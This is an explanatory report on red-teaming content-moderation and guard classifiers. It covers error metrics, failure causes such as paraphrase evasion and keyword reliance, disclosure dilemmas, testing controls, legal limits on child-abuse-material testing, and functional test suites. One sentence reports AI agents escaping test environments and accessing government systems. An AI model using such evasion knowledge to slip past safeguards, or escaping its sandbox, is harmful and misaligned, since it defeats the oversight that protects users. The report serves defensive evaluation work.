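# Controlled Red-Teaming of Content-Moderation Classifiers

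## Moderation classifiers, audits and attack tools

A content-moderation classifier is a model that scores text, images or other content against a policy, so that a service can block whatever scores above a threshold or send it to a human reviewer. Social platforms use these classifiers on posts. AI companies use them on users' prompts and the answers their models generate, where they are called guard classifiers. All of these classifiers make mistakes, and some people want to find the mistakes before the companies do. A harasser, or someone who wants forbidden instructions from a chatbot, needs only one version of a message that scores below the threshold.

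Developers and outside researchers therefore try to make classifiers fail before such people do. Red-teaming means testing a system by acting as an adversary who wants it to fail. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) recounts that the US military used the term by the 1960s for teams that modelled Soviet behaviour. Here, an audit is a planned test of a classifier against a stated question, with results that someone can act on. Red-teaming is one way to carry out such an audit, but Feffer and colleagues cite earlier security writers who held that red-teaming "is not an audit", because treating it as one may lead people to share less about their weaknesses. Whichever term is used, a thorough test of a classifier can also produce a description of how to get past it.

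### From score to action

*A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. A small language model processes a passage, and eight output layers each produce a score for one category: sexual content, hate, violence, self-harm, harassment, and the most severe forms of the first three. OpenAI's current developer guide describes a successor that also accepts images. For each category, it returns a true-or-false flag and a number between 0 and 1, where a higher number means more confidence that the content belongs in that category.

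A score has no effect until someone chooses a threshold and attaches an action to it. OpenAI advises developers to treat scores as signals for their own policy, which may filter the content, send it to a reviewer or act against the account. It also warns that policies built on the scores may need recalibration when it upgrades the underlying model. The threshold also affects who is harmed by errors. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) tested four commercial classifiers at a threshold of 0.5, then repeated the analysis at 0.7, and found that the change could widen or narrow the gaps between social groups. An audit result therefore applies to one version of a model at one threshold, and it may not hold if either changes.

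Large platforms often act on a classifier's output without involving a person. TikTok's automated systems acted on 93.8% of violating content in the EU without human review in the second half of 2025, according to figures reported by Social Media Today. Developers using OpenAI's models can request moderation scores along with a generated answer, but the scores do not affect what the model writes, so the developer has to check them before showing the answer. If the service streams the answer word by word, the scores arrive only after the full answer has been generated.

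### Counting the errors

A miss, or false negative, is violating content that the classifier lets through, and a false positive is permitted content that it flags. Recall is the share of violating content that the classifier catches. The false-positive rate is the share of permitted content that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged content that violates the policy.

Suppose a platform receives 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% violate its policy, and runs a classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 2%.

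| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating posts | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Permitted posts | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |

The classifier flags 28,800 posts and is right about 9,000 of them, so precision is about 31%. That looks poor for a system that catches nine violations in ten and wrongly flags one permitted post in fifty. The reason is that permitted posts outnumber violating ones by 99 to 1, and 2% of a very large group is still a large number. If p is the share of content that violates the policy, r is recall and f is the false-positive rate, then

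precision = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

Many violations are rarer than 1%. Markov and colleagues found self-harm in 0.04% of the user prompts they sampled and hateful threats in 0.017%. If recall and the false-positive rate stay the same, precision at 0.04% prevalence drops below 2%.

Plain accuracy, the share of all decisions that are correct, hides this. The classifier in the example is about 97.9% accurate, while a program that let every post through would be 99% accurate and catch no violations. Markov and colleagues had the same problem when they checked their human labellers' work, since agreement was high simply because most items were harmless. They switched to a deliberately unrepresentative sample for each category, with ten items that labellers had marked as violating and ten that the model had scored above 50%. TikTok (2025) reported an "accuracy rate" of 99.2% for the first half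 of 2025, which is hard to interpret without knowing which decisions it counts.

The choice of denominator can also make the same set of mistakes look large or small. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), about one removal in ten was an error, and these errors made up less than one in every thousand pieces of content produced. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) puts average precision by mid-2026 at around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram. These figures cover all enforcement, including by human reviewers, and come from samples that people label. Meta acknowledges that labellers sometimes make mistakes, and may have two people review a sample, with a third to break ties.

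Raising the threshold is the obvious way to increase precision, but it usually lowers recall. If a higher threshold cut the false-positive rate in the example to 0.2% and recall to 70%, precision would rise to about 78%, but misses would triple from 1,000 to 3,000. Meta raised the thresholds of its automated systems in early 2025 and switched off some that erred too often, as it described in *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It had estimated that one to two in ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and it claimed that the changes halved mistakes in the United States. Later in the year, Meta reported that the prevalence of violating content was about the same as before in most areas, and attributed most of the exceptions to changes in how reviewers label samples. If this is right, the changes caused few extra misses, but Meta was assessing its own systems.

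Recall is much harder to measure than precision, because someone has to review unflagged content. At the self-harm rate above, a random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain about four cases. Complaints are no substitute for this review, because they cover only cases that someone cared enough to dispute. Euronews (2026) reported that Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms, overturned 70% of the 1,400 decisions it reviewed in which platforms had left up content reported as hate speech. The 70% is therefore not a miss rate, and it covers decisions by platforms rather than by classifiers alone.

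The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) requires platforms to report accuracy, precision and recall for each type of automated moderation system, and the largest platforms must break their accuracy figures down by language. Its reporting template applies all three measures to "automatically removed content", which suits recall poorly because recall's denominator includes violations that no system removed. The first reports in the common format were due in February 2026, according to the European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity* (2026).

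Violations are rare, which is one practical reason to build tests instead of waiting for them to turn up. A tester can write or collect a few hundred violating items and count how many the classifier misses. The tester can also choose each new attempt based on the classifier's previous outputs. The resulting miss rate applies to that set of items and does not carry over to ordinary traffic, where the mix is different.

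### Why classifiers fail

A classifier learns from examples, and most of its failures go back to a difference between the examples and what people actually post.

Markov and colleagues measured how much unfamiliar wording matters by training one version of their model only on public datasets and testing it on OpenAI's real traffic. They scored it by the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises performance across all thresholds and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. For self-harm, this version scored 0.063, while a version also trained on synthetic examples and labelled samples from real traffic scored 0.621. They also found the model weak on misspellings and deliberately altered text.

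Achara and Chhabra tested the classifiers from outside for sensitivity to wording, by having a language model paraphrase comments and comparing the verdicts before and after. OpenAI's classifier changed its verdict to safe for 65% of the Reddit comments it had first rated unsafe, and two of the other three services also changed a majority to safe. Some of those changes were correct, because when the researchers read reworded versions of 100 harmful Reddit comments, they found that 16 had become harmless. The 65% is also based on the classifier's own first verdicts rather than human ones, so it measures inconsistency and overstates the rate of true misses. Even so, the gap between 16% and 65% is too wide for softened meaning to explain. Machine translation of a single sentence, a milder change, left most verdicts the same.

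Missing context causes classifiers both to flag acceptable content and to miss violations. A threat that is a violation in a message to a neighbour may be acceptable in a novel, and a slur can appear in a post that condemns it. A classifier that receives one passage at a time may be unable to tell these uses apart. OpenAI warns of a related false positive specific to guard classifiers, which flag an AI model's refusal because it discusses the harmful subject.

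Classifiers can also rely too heavily on key words. Markov and colleagues tested for this by deleting as much of each training text as they could while the model's score stayed high, which cut the average length from 722 characters to 16. They judged about 97% of the remaining fragments to be unsafe. The rest included stray punctuation and long passages that the model seemed to have memorised. Their human red team found that a hash sign alone raised the hate score, probably because many of the hateful training examples were tweets, and that words which can refer to race raised it in sentences about animals. Relying on particular words causes false positives when the words are used innocently and misses when a hateful post doesn't contain them.

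Coverage is also uneven across languages, groups and media. Only about 5% of Markov and colleagues' training samples were in languages other than English, and they had not rigorously evaluated their model on those languages. OpenAI has since claimed better accuracy across forty languages for its newer model. Achara and Chhabra measured demographic parity, which compares how often a classifier flags content associated with different groups, and found the widest gaps for sexual orientation in all four services. Their study covered only English. A small gap does not prove that a classifier works well, since a baseline that assigned labels at random had almost no gap. Several categories in OpenAI's current model cover only text, so an image sent alone scores zero in them even if it contains harmful content of that kind.

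### What an audit can produce

The output of an audit can be anything from a percentage to a working program. In rising order of usefulness to an attacker, the possibilities are these:

1. An aggregate error rate, such as a recall of 90% on hate speech. An attacker learns that misses exist, which is true of every classifier. A developer does not learn much more. Averages can also cover up a fault: in Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) the rate of mistakes for the last quarter of 2025 was steady, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the false positives.
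2. A named class of weakness, such as "misses more when the wording is unfamiliar". This narrows the search for both sides, but an attacker still has to do the searching.
3. A single misclassified item. It is proof that one piece of content gets through, and anyone can copy it until the developer fixes the fault. A reader with some experience may also guess the pattern behind it.
4. A reusable method, meaning a set of steps that turns content which the classifier would catch into content which it misses. The damage no longer stops at one message.
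5. An automated generator, which applies a method without human effort and can produce new evasive content as fast as the classifier can read it.

The order is a rule of thumb, because it accounts for help with evasion but not for the harm in the content itself. For example, publishing a single item that contained working instructions for a weapon would be worse than publishing a method for getting mild insults past a filter.

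### When a finding becomes a tool

People who fund, review or publish audits need to say where on that list a research finding becomes a deployable attack tool. In this report, a deployable attack tool is an artefact that meets three conditions: it works on live systems, applies to new content and needs little skill to use. This working definition is the report's own and has no standing in law or industry standards.

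A public list of test sentences is not normally an attack tool. Anyone can paste the sentences into a live system and some may get through, but each carries only its own message, so the list does not help someone who wants to say something else. A very large list might, because a skilled reader could find patterns in it or train a generator on it. Feffer and colleagues note one collection of this size, the 38,961 red-team attacks on several of its language models that Anthropic released to help others test theirs. A short list can be worse than a long one if every sentence on it gets past a named classifier in the same way, because the examples then show readers the method.

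A generator that works only on an obsolete model does not meet the condition about live systems, provided someone has checked that it fails on current models. The target's retirement is weak evidence by itself. Achara and Chhabra tested a version of OpenAI's classifier that the company's current guide no longer lists, and they suggested reusing their reworded comments to compare later versions. The change of name does not show whether the weakness went away, and their results give a reason to doubt that it did, since the same kind of rewording worked against classifiers from three companies. A generator built against a retired model should be treated as effective against live systems until it has failed against the current ones.

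The hardest case is a paper that describes a method but withholds the code. If a specialist would need several weeks to rebuild the method, the paper fails the condition about skill. If the method fits in a sentence, withholding the code protects nobody. Most papers fall between these two cases, and AI models that write code keep making it easier to turn a description into a program. The test should therefore be how much skill a reader needs today. An unchanged paper can become a deployable tool some years after publication, so any verdict under the definition should include a date and the name of the system it concerns.

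### Specific enough to repair

To fix a classifier, developers need to know which kinds of input it gets wrong, and they can't learn that from a figure such as 80% recall on a category. Markov and colleagues could reduce their model's tendency to treat the names of groups as hateful because they knew which sentence patterns caused the errors. They wrote templates that applied the same insult to a group of people in some sentences and to an object in others, and generated 69,000 examples from them. The model's precision-recall score for hateful content rose from 0.417 to 0.551, although some of the bias remained.

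That fault was a false positive, and the details of a false positive are of little use to someone who wants to evade the classifier. To fix a miss, however, a developer needs to know which wording got through, in which category and with what score, and an attacker would want the same information. This creates a dilemma for controlled red-teaming, because removing the details that would help an attacker also removes most of what the developer needs.

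Testers can ease this dilemma by giving the failing items to the developer privately and publishing only the type of weakness and the failure rate. Outsiders must then take the finding on trust, however, and when several companies' classifiers share the weakness, all of those companies need the details. Feffer and colleagues reviewed six red-teaming exercises, half of which made examples of harmful behaviour public, and found no standard procedure for deciding what to disclose.

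## Controls on the target, the test content and the testers

By the end of an audit, the testers may have a file of posts that get past the classifier. Withholding the file from publication does not prevent a leak or stop a tester from keeping a copy. Much of the risk therefore depends on what the testers decide before they begin: which system to test, where to run it, what content to use and who may see it. Each choice can prevent some kind of misuse, but most also make the results less informative.

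### Choosing the target

The most direct test uses the live service. A test post goes through everything a real post would, including spam filters, limits on new accounts and human review, and the tester sees the outcome. This option also protects users least, because people can read any hateful post that gets through. The tester can post in a closed group with no other members, but then no user can report the post, and the service may apply different rules to closed groups. Some companies, including OpenAI, avoid exposing users to test content by letting developers send text straight to the classifier.

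A private copy is the same classifier running on separate machines. No test content reaches users, and the developer can keep the version and threshold fixed during the audit. The results apply only to the classifier, so if the live service also restricts new accounts, for example, they will overstate how much hateful content reaches users. Giving testers the model file is risky because anyone who obtained it could try content against it without limit and without the developer noticing. The developer can instead keep the file and let testers send items to the classifier. Testers can then see that it fails on a type of post, but they can't inspect the model to find out why.

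A surrogate target is a replica, or a similar classifier, that testers use in place of the live one. Outsiders can test a surrogate without the developer's help and without having to find out which content gets past a system people rely on. FAR.AI, a non-profit research organisation, tested a defence pipeline it had built itself.

Results from a surrogate may not transfer to the live classifier, because classifiers trained on different examples learn different associations. If a surrogate for Markov and colleagues' model were trained on forum posts instead of tweets, for example, it would probably not react to hash signs, but it would have other faults. The live service may also use a different threshold or run several filters in sequence, and its developer may have updated it since the testers built the surrogate.

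A surrogate can have the same miss rate as the live classifier but miss different posts. Suppose that each misses 40 of the same 400 hateful posts, a miss rate of 10%. If they have only 10 misses in common, the live classifier catches 30 of the posts that the surrogate misses, and the test overlooks 30 posts that the live classifier misses. If their misses were unrelated, they would share about four by chance, so an overlap of 10 suggests that the classifiers have some weakness in common, though not much.

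Testers can check how much the surrogate's misses overlap with the live classifier's by sending a small random sample of items to the live classifier. The sample has to include items that the surrogate caught, since otherwise it can't reveal items that only the live classifier misses. This brings back some of the risk that the surrogate avoided, but for a few dozen items instead of hundreds.

Broad types of weakness probably transfer from a surrogate to the live system better than individual items do, as Achara and Chhabra's results for rewording suggest. This helps researchers who have no access to the live system, but it also means that using a surrogate gives less protection than it seems to, because a method that works on the surrogate may well work on the live system.

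### Isolation, logs and stopping rules

An isolated test machine can reach only the target. This prevents a script that produces hateful test posts from sending them to a real forum by mistake, and it stops a tester from quietly trying a promising post on another service. Isolation matters more when an AI agent runs the tests, since AI agents have recently broken out of test environments and accessed government systems, according to the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

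Testing on an isolated machine separates posts from their context. A post's meaning often depends on the message it answers, the page it links to or a recent joke. Testers have to supply that material themselves or leave it out. If they leave it out, they will learn little about the errors that come from missing context.

A query log records who sent each item, when, to which version of the classifier, and what score it received. Developers need this to reproduce a failure, and a supervisor can use it to spot a tester who has gone beyond the plan. But if the log contains the full text of every item, anyone with access can sort it by score to find the ones that got past the classifier. It is safer to log an item number and keep the text in an encrypted store that someone else controls. Repairs then take longer, because the developer has to get the log and the text from two different people.

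A stopping rule sets out in advance when the testers must stop. Without one, a tester who has already shown that a weakness exists may keep refining it until it becomes a reusable method. The price of stopping is uncertainty about rare errors. If the true miss rate is p and the test items are a random sample, the chance that the classifier catches all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives

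p ≈ 3 / n

If a classifier catches all 100 items in a test, the tester can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about 3%. Lowering that limit to 0.3% takes 1,000 items without a miss. This calculation doesn't apply when testers base each attempt on the result of the last one, because those attempts are not a random sample.

Before the first query, the testers should write down the rule for when to stop testing. Otherwise, a developer can stop when the figures look good, which would make the published miss rate too low.

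### What goes into the test

Reusing public items is the safest way to fill a test because they give an attacker nothing new. But the developer may have trained the classifier on them, in which case it will do better on the test than on new posts. Public collections can also be a poor match for real traffic, as Markov and colleagues found.

Testers can avoid dangerous content by using harmless stand-ins. Some guard classifiers take their policy as ordinary text, so a tester can write a policy that forbids talk of gardening and count how often messages about gardening get through. Those messages are harmless, but a method that gets them through could still work against real policies. Stand-ins work well for testing basic functions, such as whether the classifier processes all of a long message, but poorly for testing its judgement, because it may have been trained on thousands of examples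 of hate speech and hardly any rules about gardening. A classifier with fixed categories would need retraining to enforce the new policy, and the retrained version would be a surrogate for the original.

For hate speech, testers can sometimes make the posts milder by replacing real groups with invented ones. This is easier on the people who have to read the posts, but it leaves out a necessary test of how the classifier reacts to the names of real groups.

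Testers can also store only the items they need and delete them on a fixed date, so that less can leak and people who join the team later can't browse through them. After deletion, though, no one can check whether the labels were right or run the same items against a repaired classifier. Even the items that the classifier caught are useful for a retest, because they show whether the repair broke something that used to work. It makes more sense to delete items after an event, such as a successful retest, than on a date chosen before the audit began. Researchers who want others to repeat the test can share the items under gated access.

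### Who does the testing

Organisations can check testers' identities, employers and past conduct, and have them sign an agreement on what they may keep. Bounty programmes, which pay outsiders to find weaknesses, may set similar conditions. Vetting makes it less likely that a tester joined to take the findings elsewhere, but it also narrows who takes part. Someone who has received abuse in a minority language for years may know more about how it is worded than a security professional does, but have no employer to vouch for them.

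Under separated access, no one person has everything an attacker would want. One tester writes the items without seeing the scores, and another sees the scores listed by item number without the text, so a leak from either reveals little. This works when the testers write every item beforehand, but not for an adaptive test, in which the writer has to know how the classifier answered the last attempt.

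Testing can also harm the testers. The clearest evidence comes from professional content moderators. In 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle a lawsuit by moderators in the United States who said that the work had caused post-traumatic stress and other conditions. The settlement shows that the complaint was serious, but not how common the harm is. The UK government expects a similar problem among people who test AI models for child abuse imagery. PublicTechnology's *New laws aim to tackle AI generated child abuse material* (2025) reported that an expert group would support researchers "who could be emotionally affected by the testing process".

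Neither of them measures the effects on people who test classifiers. Their exposure is usually shorter than a moderator's, since an audit may last only a few weeks. But moderators read abuse that other people wrote, while a red-teamer may have to invent it, sometimes about a group to which they belong. Sensible precautions include a daily limit on exposure, access to counselling, and the right to stop without giving a reason. Managers can also blur images or show them in greyscale. These precautions reduce accuracy, because blurred images are harder to label and a team that rotates often will label less consistently. That loss seems acceptable, particularly as exhausted people also make mistakes.

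### Five principles and a safety case

All of these controls assume that the testers know what they are trying to find out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, proposed a way to settle that in *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems*. It wrote the principles for companies that build the most capable models, but little in them is specific to those companies. The summary in the AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* presents them as five steps:

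1. State the requirements. The developer turns a rule for users into a rule for safeguards, so that "users are not allowed to carry out cyber attacks with the model" becomes "the safeguards must prevent users from doing so". It should also say which attackers it has in mind and what it assumes about them.
2. Establish a safeguards plan. System safeguards stop people who have access from getting harmful results, access safeguards keep some people out altogether, and maintenance safeguards keep the others working over time. Security against theft of the model is a separate matter.
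3. Document the evidence. This can include red-teaming of one component or of all of them together, tests on existing datasets, and automated attacks. Outside experts should either gather the evidence or assess what the developer has gathered.
4. Plan regular reassessment, because people will find new ways past safeguards that were adequate at launch.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan for reassessment are sufficient. The developer writes a justification and lets outsiders criticise it. The AISI also sees value in publishing a version, with redactions if necessary.

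The steps don't set a standard for how good a safeguard has to be. A developer could follow all five, find that its classifier misses 12% of attempts, and still not know whether to launch. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* addresses this with an example of a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The institute wrote the paper with Redwood Research, MATS and MIT.

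In the example, a hypothetical developer has a red team estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. Testing everything at once is often impractical, so the team tests the components separately and combines the results. The developer then enters the combined figure into an "uplift model", along with estimates of how dangerous the AI system's abilities are and how people might misuse them. The model estimates how much the extra effort would discourage real attackers and produces an estimate of risk, which the developer can compare with a limit set beforehand. After launch, the developer keeps updating the estimate through further tests or a bounty programme, and improves the safeguards or changes the deployment if the risk becomes too high.

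This approach is attractive because other people can inspect how a test result leads to a decision. However, the result is only as good as the inputs, and some of them are very hard to measure, such as how many attackers give up when a task becomes slow. Combining separate tests is also risky. Two filters that each miss 10% of attempts will together miss 1% if their errors are unrelated, but 10% if they fail on the same posts.

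### An invented audit

Suppose a discussion forum uses a classifier to block hate speech in English and Polish. The forum automatically blocks any post that scores above 0.7 and suspends accounts after repeated blocks. Its managers want to know whether they can keep relying on the classifier in both languages.

They begin with the harm that they want to limit: no more than one in five people who set out to post hate speech should eventually succeed. The attacker they have in mind is an ordinary user with no technical skill. According to the forum's records, about 30% of people whose post is blocked reword it and try again. If m is the miss rate and r is the share who try again, and each new attempt has the same chance as the first, then the chance of eventual success is

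s = m / (1 − r(1 − m))

With r at 30%, s reaches 20% when m is about 15%. The forum therefore requires a miss rate of no more than 15% in each language. It also caps the false-positive rate at 2%, because otherwise it could meet the target by lowering the threshold until the classifier blocked nearly everything.

The forum sets up a private copy of the classifier on an isolated machine, using the same version and threshold as the live system. The testers take 200 posts in each language that human moderators removed before the forum had a classifier. Later posts would skew the results, because those the classifier removed include no misses and those users reported after it let them through are all misses. Vetted writers add 200 new posts in each language, since the old ones may use dated wording. Two moderators confirm that every one of these posts breaks the policy. The testers also draw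 1,000 permitted posts in each language. The writers finish before anyone runs the classifier, and a separate analyst sees the scores.

The stopping rule allows one submission per item, or 2,800 queries in all, and the test ends there whatever the results. If an item leaves the isolated machine, the testers stop at once. If the analyst notices a pattern behind many of the misses, she reports it to the developer, and nobody writes further examples to confirm it.

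| | English | Polish |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful posts missed, out of 400 | 40 | 84 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 21% |
| 95% confidence interval | 7% to 13% | 17% to 25% |
| Estimated chance of eventual success | 14% | 28% |

The false-positive rate is about 1% in both languages. The classifier meets the requirement in English but not in Polish, and the confidence intervals are narrow enough that chance is unlikely to explain either result. The managers consider suspending accounts after a single blocked post, but this would not be enough, because even if it cut the share of people who try again to 10%, the estimate for Polish would fall only to 23%. They decide to leave the English system as it is and to have moderators review Polish posts that score between 0.4 and 0.7 until the developer improves the classifier. They will repeat the test with new items every six months and after every update.

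The assumption that a second attempt has the same chance of success as the first is questionable, because people learn from being blocked. The real success rates are therefore likely to be higher in both languages. The stopping rule prevented the testers from measuring how much higher, but it also meant they finished without a method for getting hate speech onto the forum. That trade-off is reasonable for a forum worried about ordinary users, but it would be a mistake for a company that expects organised groups to spend weeks trying to get past the classifier.

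### Content that is illegal to possess

The forum could at least store its test posts lawfully, but a tester may commit a crime by creating or storing even one item of child sexual abuse material.

In the United States, federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce, distribute or possess child sexual abuse material. The definition in section 2256 of Title 18 of the US Code includes computer-generated images that are indistinguishable from images of a real child, so a tester can't avoid the law by using realistic synthetic images. Section 2252A offers a defence to someone who possessed fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the authorities, without letting anyone else see them. This could protect someone who comes across an image by accident, but it is little help to a tester, who would need to keep hundreds of images long enough to score them. Section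 2252A has no general exception for safety research. A prosecutor might decline to charge a well-meaning researcher, but a company's lawyers are unlikely to approve a test on that basis.

Online services in the United States handle this material when they find it because they must report it to a national clearing house. They are legally protected when they report and preserve what they find, but that protection does not entitle them to build a collection for testing.

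UK testers face a similar risk. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies "are legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" if they test whether an AI model can produce such images, and that developers therefore cannot tell when their safeguards fail. The Internet Watch Foundation is a British charity that finds such images online and works to have them removed. Its *AI imagery getting more ‘extreme’ as IWF welcomes new rules* (2025) pointed out that testers could commit an offence by accidentally creating an illegal image. Under the Criminal Justice Act 1988, people who possess such an image can argue that they had a legitimate reason, but only after they have been charged.

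In the UK, section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* allows the Secretary of State to create defences for people the government has authorised to test technology. Ministers can attach conditions to an authorisation, make breaking them an offence punishable by a fine, suspend or withdraw the authorisation, and charge fees to recover the cost. According to the memorandum, Parliament must approve the regulations that set up the authorisation scheme, but individual authorisations need no vote. The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers.

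Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but it only gives ministers the power to make regulations. A tester has no defence until those regulations are in force and the government has authorised that tester under them. The conditions for testing also had to be worked out, and in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material*, the AI Security Institute said that it and the Home Office would consult experts on how to prevent leaks, set limits on the testing and protect researchers' wellbeing. The institute expects the government to authorise only a small number of organisations.

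Another difficulty is that section 111 may not cover tests of some classifiers. It covers tests of whether a technology may have been made to create illegal material, or may be used to create it. Testing a guard classifier inside an image generator probably qualifies, because testing the generator means testing its safeguards. But a classifier that scans uploads to a social platform doesn't create anything, and the section doesn't mention detection. The government could argue that testing such a classifier is "in connection with" a test that the section covers, but a cautious company would want the government to confirm this in writing.

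The gap matters because UK regulators want more of this detection. Murray (2026), the minister responsible for online safety, told Parliament in *Updates to Ofcom's Online Safety Codes of Practice* that Ofcom, the communications regulator, recommends that relevant services use technology to detect previously unidentified abuse images. The new measures should take effect from early 2027 if Parliament approves them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material*. Services will then need to know how often their classifiers miss illegal images, and section 111 may not help them measure this. The AISI lists reliable detection in training data and in the output of AI models among the unsolved technical problems.

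### Testing without the material

Developers have so far had to rely mostly on what the AISI calls "indirect and imperfect methods", and how imperfect these are depends on what the tester wants to measure.

Hash matching is the easiest part to test. It compares a digital fingerprint of each upload with a list of fingerprints of known illegal images, and a service can block a match without anyone viewing it. A tester can add the fingerprints of some harmless photographs to a test copy of the list, upload the photographs, and check that the system blocks and reports them. This tests whether blocking and reporting work for listed images, but not whether the system can detect new ones, which hash matching is not designed to find. The scans that British border officers run on travellers' devices have the same limit. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* factsheet (2026),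 these take about 15 seconds and detect only material already in a police database.

A classifier for new images is harder to test, but testers can measure its false positives in full because the images it wrongly flags are lawful. They can run it on family holiday photographs and pictures of adults who look young, and count how many it flags. Such mistakes could lead a service to report an innocent parent to the police.

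Missed detections are the main difficulty. Testers can use lawful images to check separately whether the classifier estimates age correctly and whether it recognises sexual content involving adults. A classifier that fails either test will probably fail at the combined task. One that does well on both may still fail at the combined task, and lawful images can't show whether it will.

When testing a guard classifier that screens written requests to an image generator, the tester can disconnect the generator. The classifier still classifies each request but no image is produced, so the tester won't learn whether the requests that got through would have produced anything illegal. Testers also need legal advice when they use only text, because the offences to which the new UK defence can apply include publishing obscene articles and possessing guidance on abusing children. This suggests that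 Parliament saw some risk in written material too.

The only way to measure misses directly is to run the classifier where the images are held. A police unit or another body that lawfully holds such material could do this and report the totals, if its legal powers extend to testing. The developer would learn the miss rate without seeing an image, but would have no examples to help work out what went wrong. The body could help by breaking the misses down by image quality, apparent age, or whether the image was synthetic. Each breakdown would give the developer a better idea of what to repair, but would also reveal more to an attacker if it leaked.

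## Fixed test suites and formal verification

Testers can break misses down by type for text as well as images, and those who write their own items can choose the types in advance. A fixed test suite is a list of items with the correct verdict for each. The tester runs the classifier on the whole list and counts the errors. Because nobody rewrites an item after seeing its score, the test doesn't produce a new method of evasion. Formal verification uses mathematics to check a whole region of possible inputs, so it doesn't need new text.

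### Testing one ability at a time

A functional test checks whether a program can do one specific thing. In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed the idea from software engineering because developers could learn little about what a model got wrong from its overall scores on hate speech datasets. They listed 59 abilities, based on earlier research and interviews with 21 employees of organisations that deal with online hate, and kept 29 for which the right answer was clear. They left out humour, for instance, because people disagree about when a joke is hateful.

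In 18 of the 29 tests, every sentence is hateful and uses one form of expression, such as a threat, a slur or a misspelling. The sentences in the other 11 are acceptable but closely resemble hateful ones. Here is a mild pair about an invented people, the Norlanders:

- "Norlanders are fools." (The classifier should flag this.)
- "Norlanders are not fools." (The classifier should let this through.)

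A classifier that relies only on the words "Norlanders" and "fools" will flag both sentences. It classifies the first correctly but for the wrong reason, which only its error on the second reveals. The tester has to consider both results together, because a classifier that flags everything gets the first sentence right and one that flags nothing gets the second right.

Most of the sentences came from templates with a gap for the name of a group. Röttger and colleagues filled the gap with each of seven groups, including women, Muslims and disabled people, to compare a model's performance across groups. Five annotators checked each sentence, and 3,728 remained after the researchers removed the doubtful ones. That number overstates the variety, because 3,495 of the original 3,901 sentences came from only 460 templates. A model that misclassifies one sentence will often misclassify others from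 the same template.

The researchers tested two versions of BERT, an early language model, which they had trained on different public datasets. They also tested two commercial services of the time, Google Jigsaw's Perspective and Two Hat's SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| | Hateful sentences | Acceptable sentences | Negated hate only | All sentences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
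| BERT, first dataset | 75.5 | 36.0 | 12.8 | 63.2 |
| BERT, second dataset | 65.5 | 48.5 | 12.0 | 60.2 |
| Perspective | 89.5 | 48.2 | 3.8 | 76.6 |
| SiftNinja | 9.0 | 86.6 | 96.2 | 33.2 |

Perspective flagged nearly all the sentences that negated a hateful statement, and more than 80% of those that quoted or mentioned hate to condemn it. SiftNinja's high score on negation is misleading, because it also let through 91% of the hateful sentences. The last column is the least useful, since about 69% of the sentences are hateful and a program that flagged everything would therefore be right 69% of the time, more often than either version of BERT.

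The breakdown also revealed a difference between the two versions of BERT, which had scored almost the same on test data from their own datasets. On the HateCheck templates, the first correctly classified 35% of the sentences about women and 71% of those about disabled people, while the second correctly classified 52% and 37%. Because the models had the same design, the training data probably caused the difference, so a developer could start by examining that data.

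A functional test can prove that a weakness exists, but Röttger and colleagues warned that passing one shows only that this particular weakness didn't appear. Their suite also covered only single English texts. *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022) extended the approach to ten languages, with 27 tests in most of them. It dropped the tests for reclaimed slurs because most of the languages had no direct equivalent, so an ability that matters in one language may have no test in another.

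### Comparing current moderators

The models tested in HateCheck are now outdated, but public test sentences are still an easy way to compare newer ones. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) tested every moderator on the same items, about 200 from each of seven public benchmarks, roughly half of them harmful. The moderators included four guard classifiers and six general-purpose language models. The language models had to either flag each item or let it through.

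Among the general-purpose models, Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the benign items and missed only 8% of the harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% of the benign items but missed 54% of the harmful ones. All four guard classifiers had fewer false positives than the average general-purpose model, but ShieldGemma missed 50% of harmful items and Llama Guard 3 missed 35%. ShieldGemma's policy covers only four types of harm, so some of the items it missed fall outside that policy.

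Which moderator is best depends on how common harmful content is and how much worse a miss is than a false positive. If p is the share of harmful content, f the false-positive rate, m the miss rate, and λ the number of false positives that are as bad as one miss, Hu's formula for the cost of errors is

cost = (1 − p)·f + p·λ·m

With 1% harmful content and λ set to 1, OLMo-2-7B has the lowest cost of the six general-purpose models, at about 0.10, but a program that flagged nothing would have a cost of only 0.01. Anyone who runs a moderator must think a miss is much worse than a false positive, and the ranking means little until they specify how much worse.

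Hu also measured whether the models' confidence could help human reviewers. When people took over the half of the items Gemma-2-9B was least confident about, its error rate on the rest fell from 17% to 8%. OLMo-2-7B's error rate fell only from 32% to 25%, because the model was confident about many of its mistakes.

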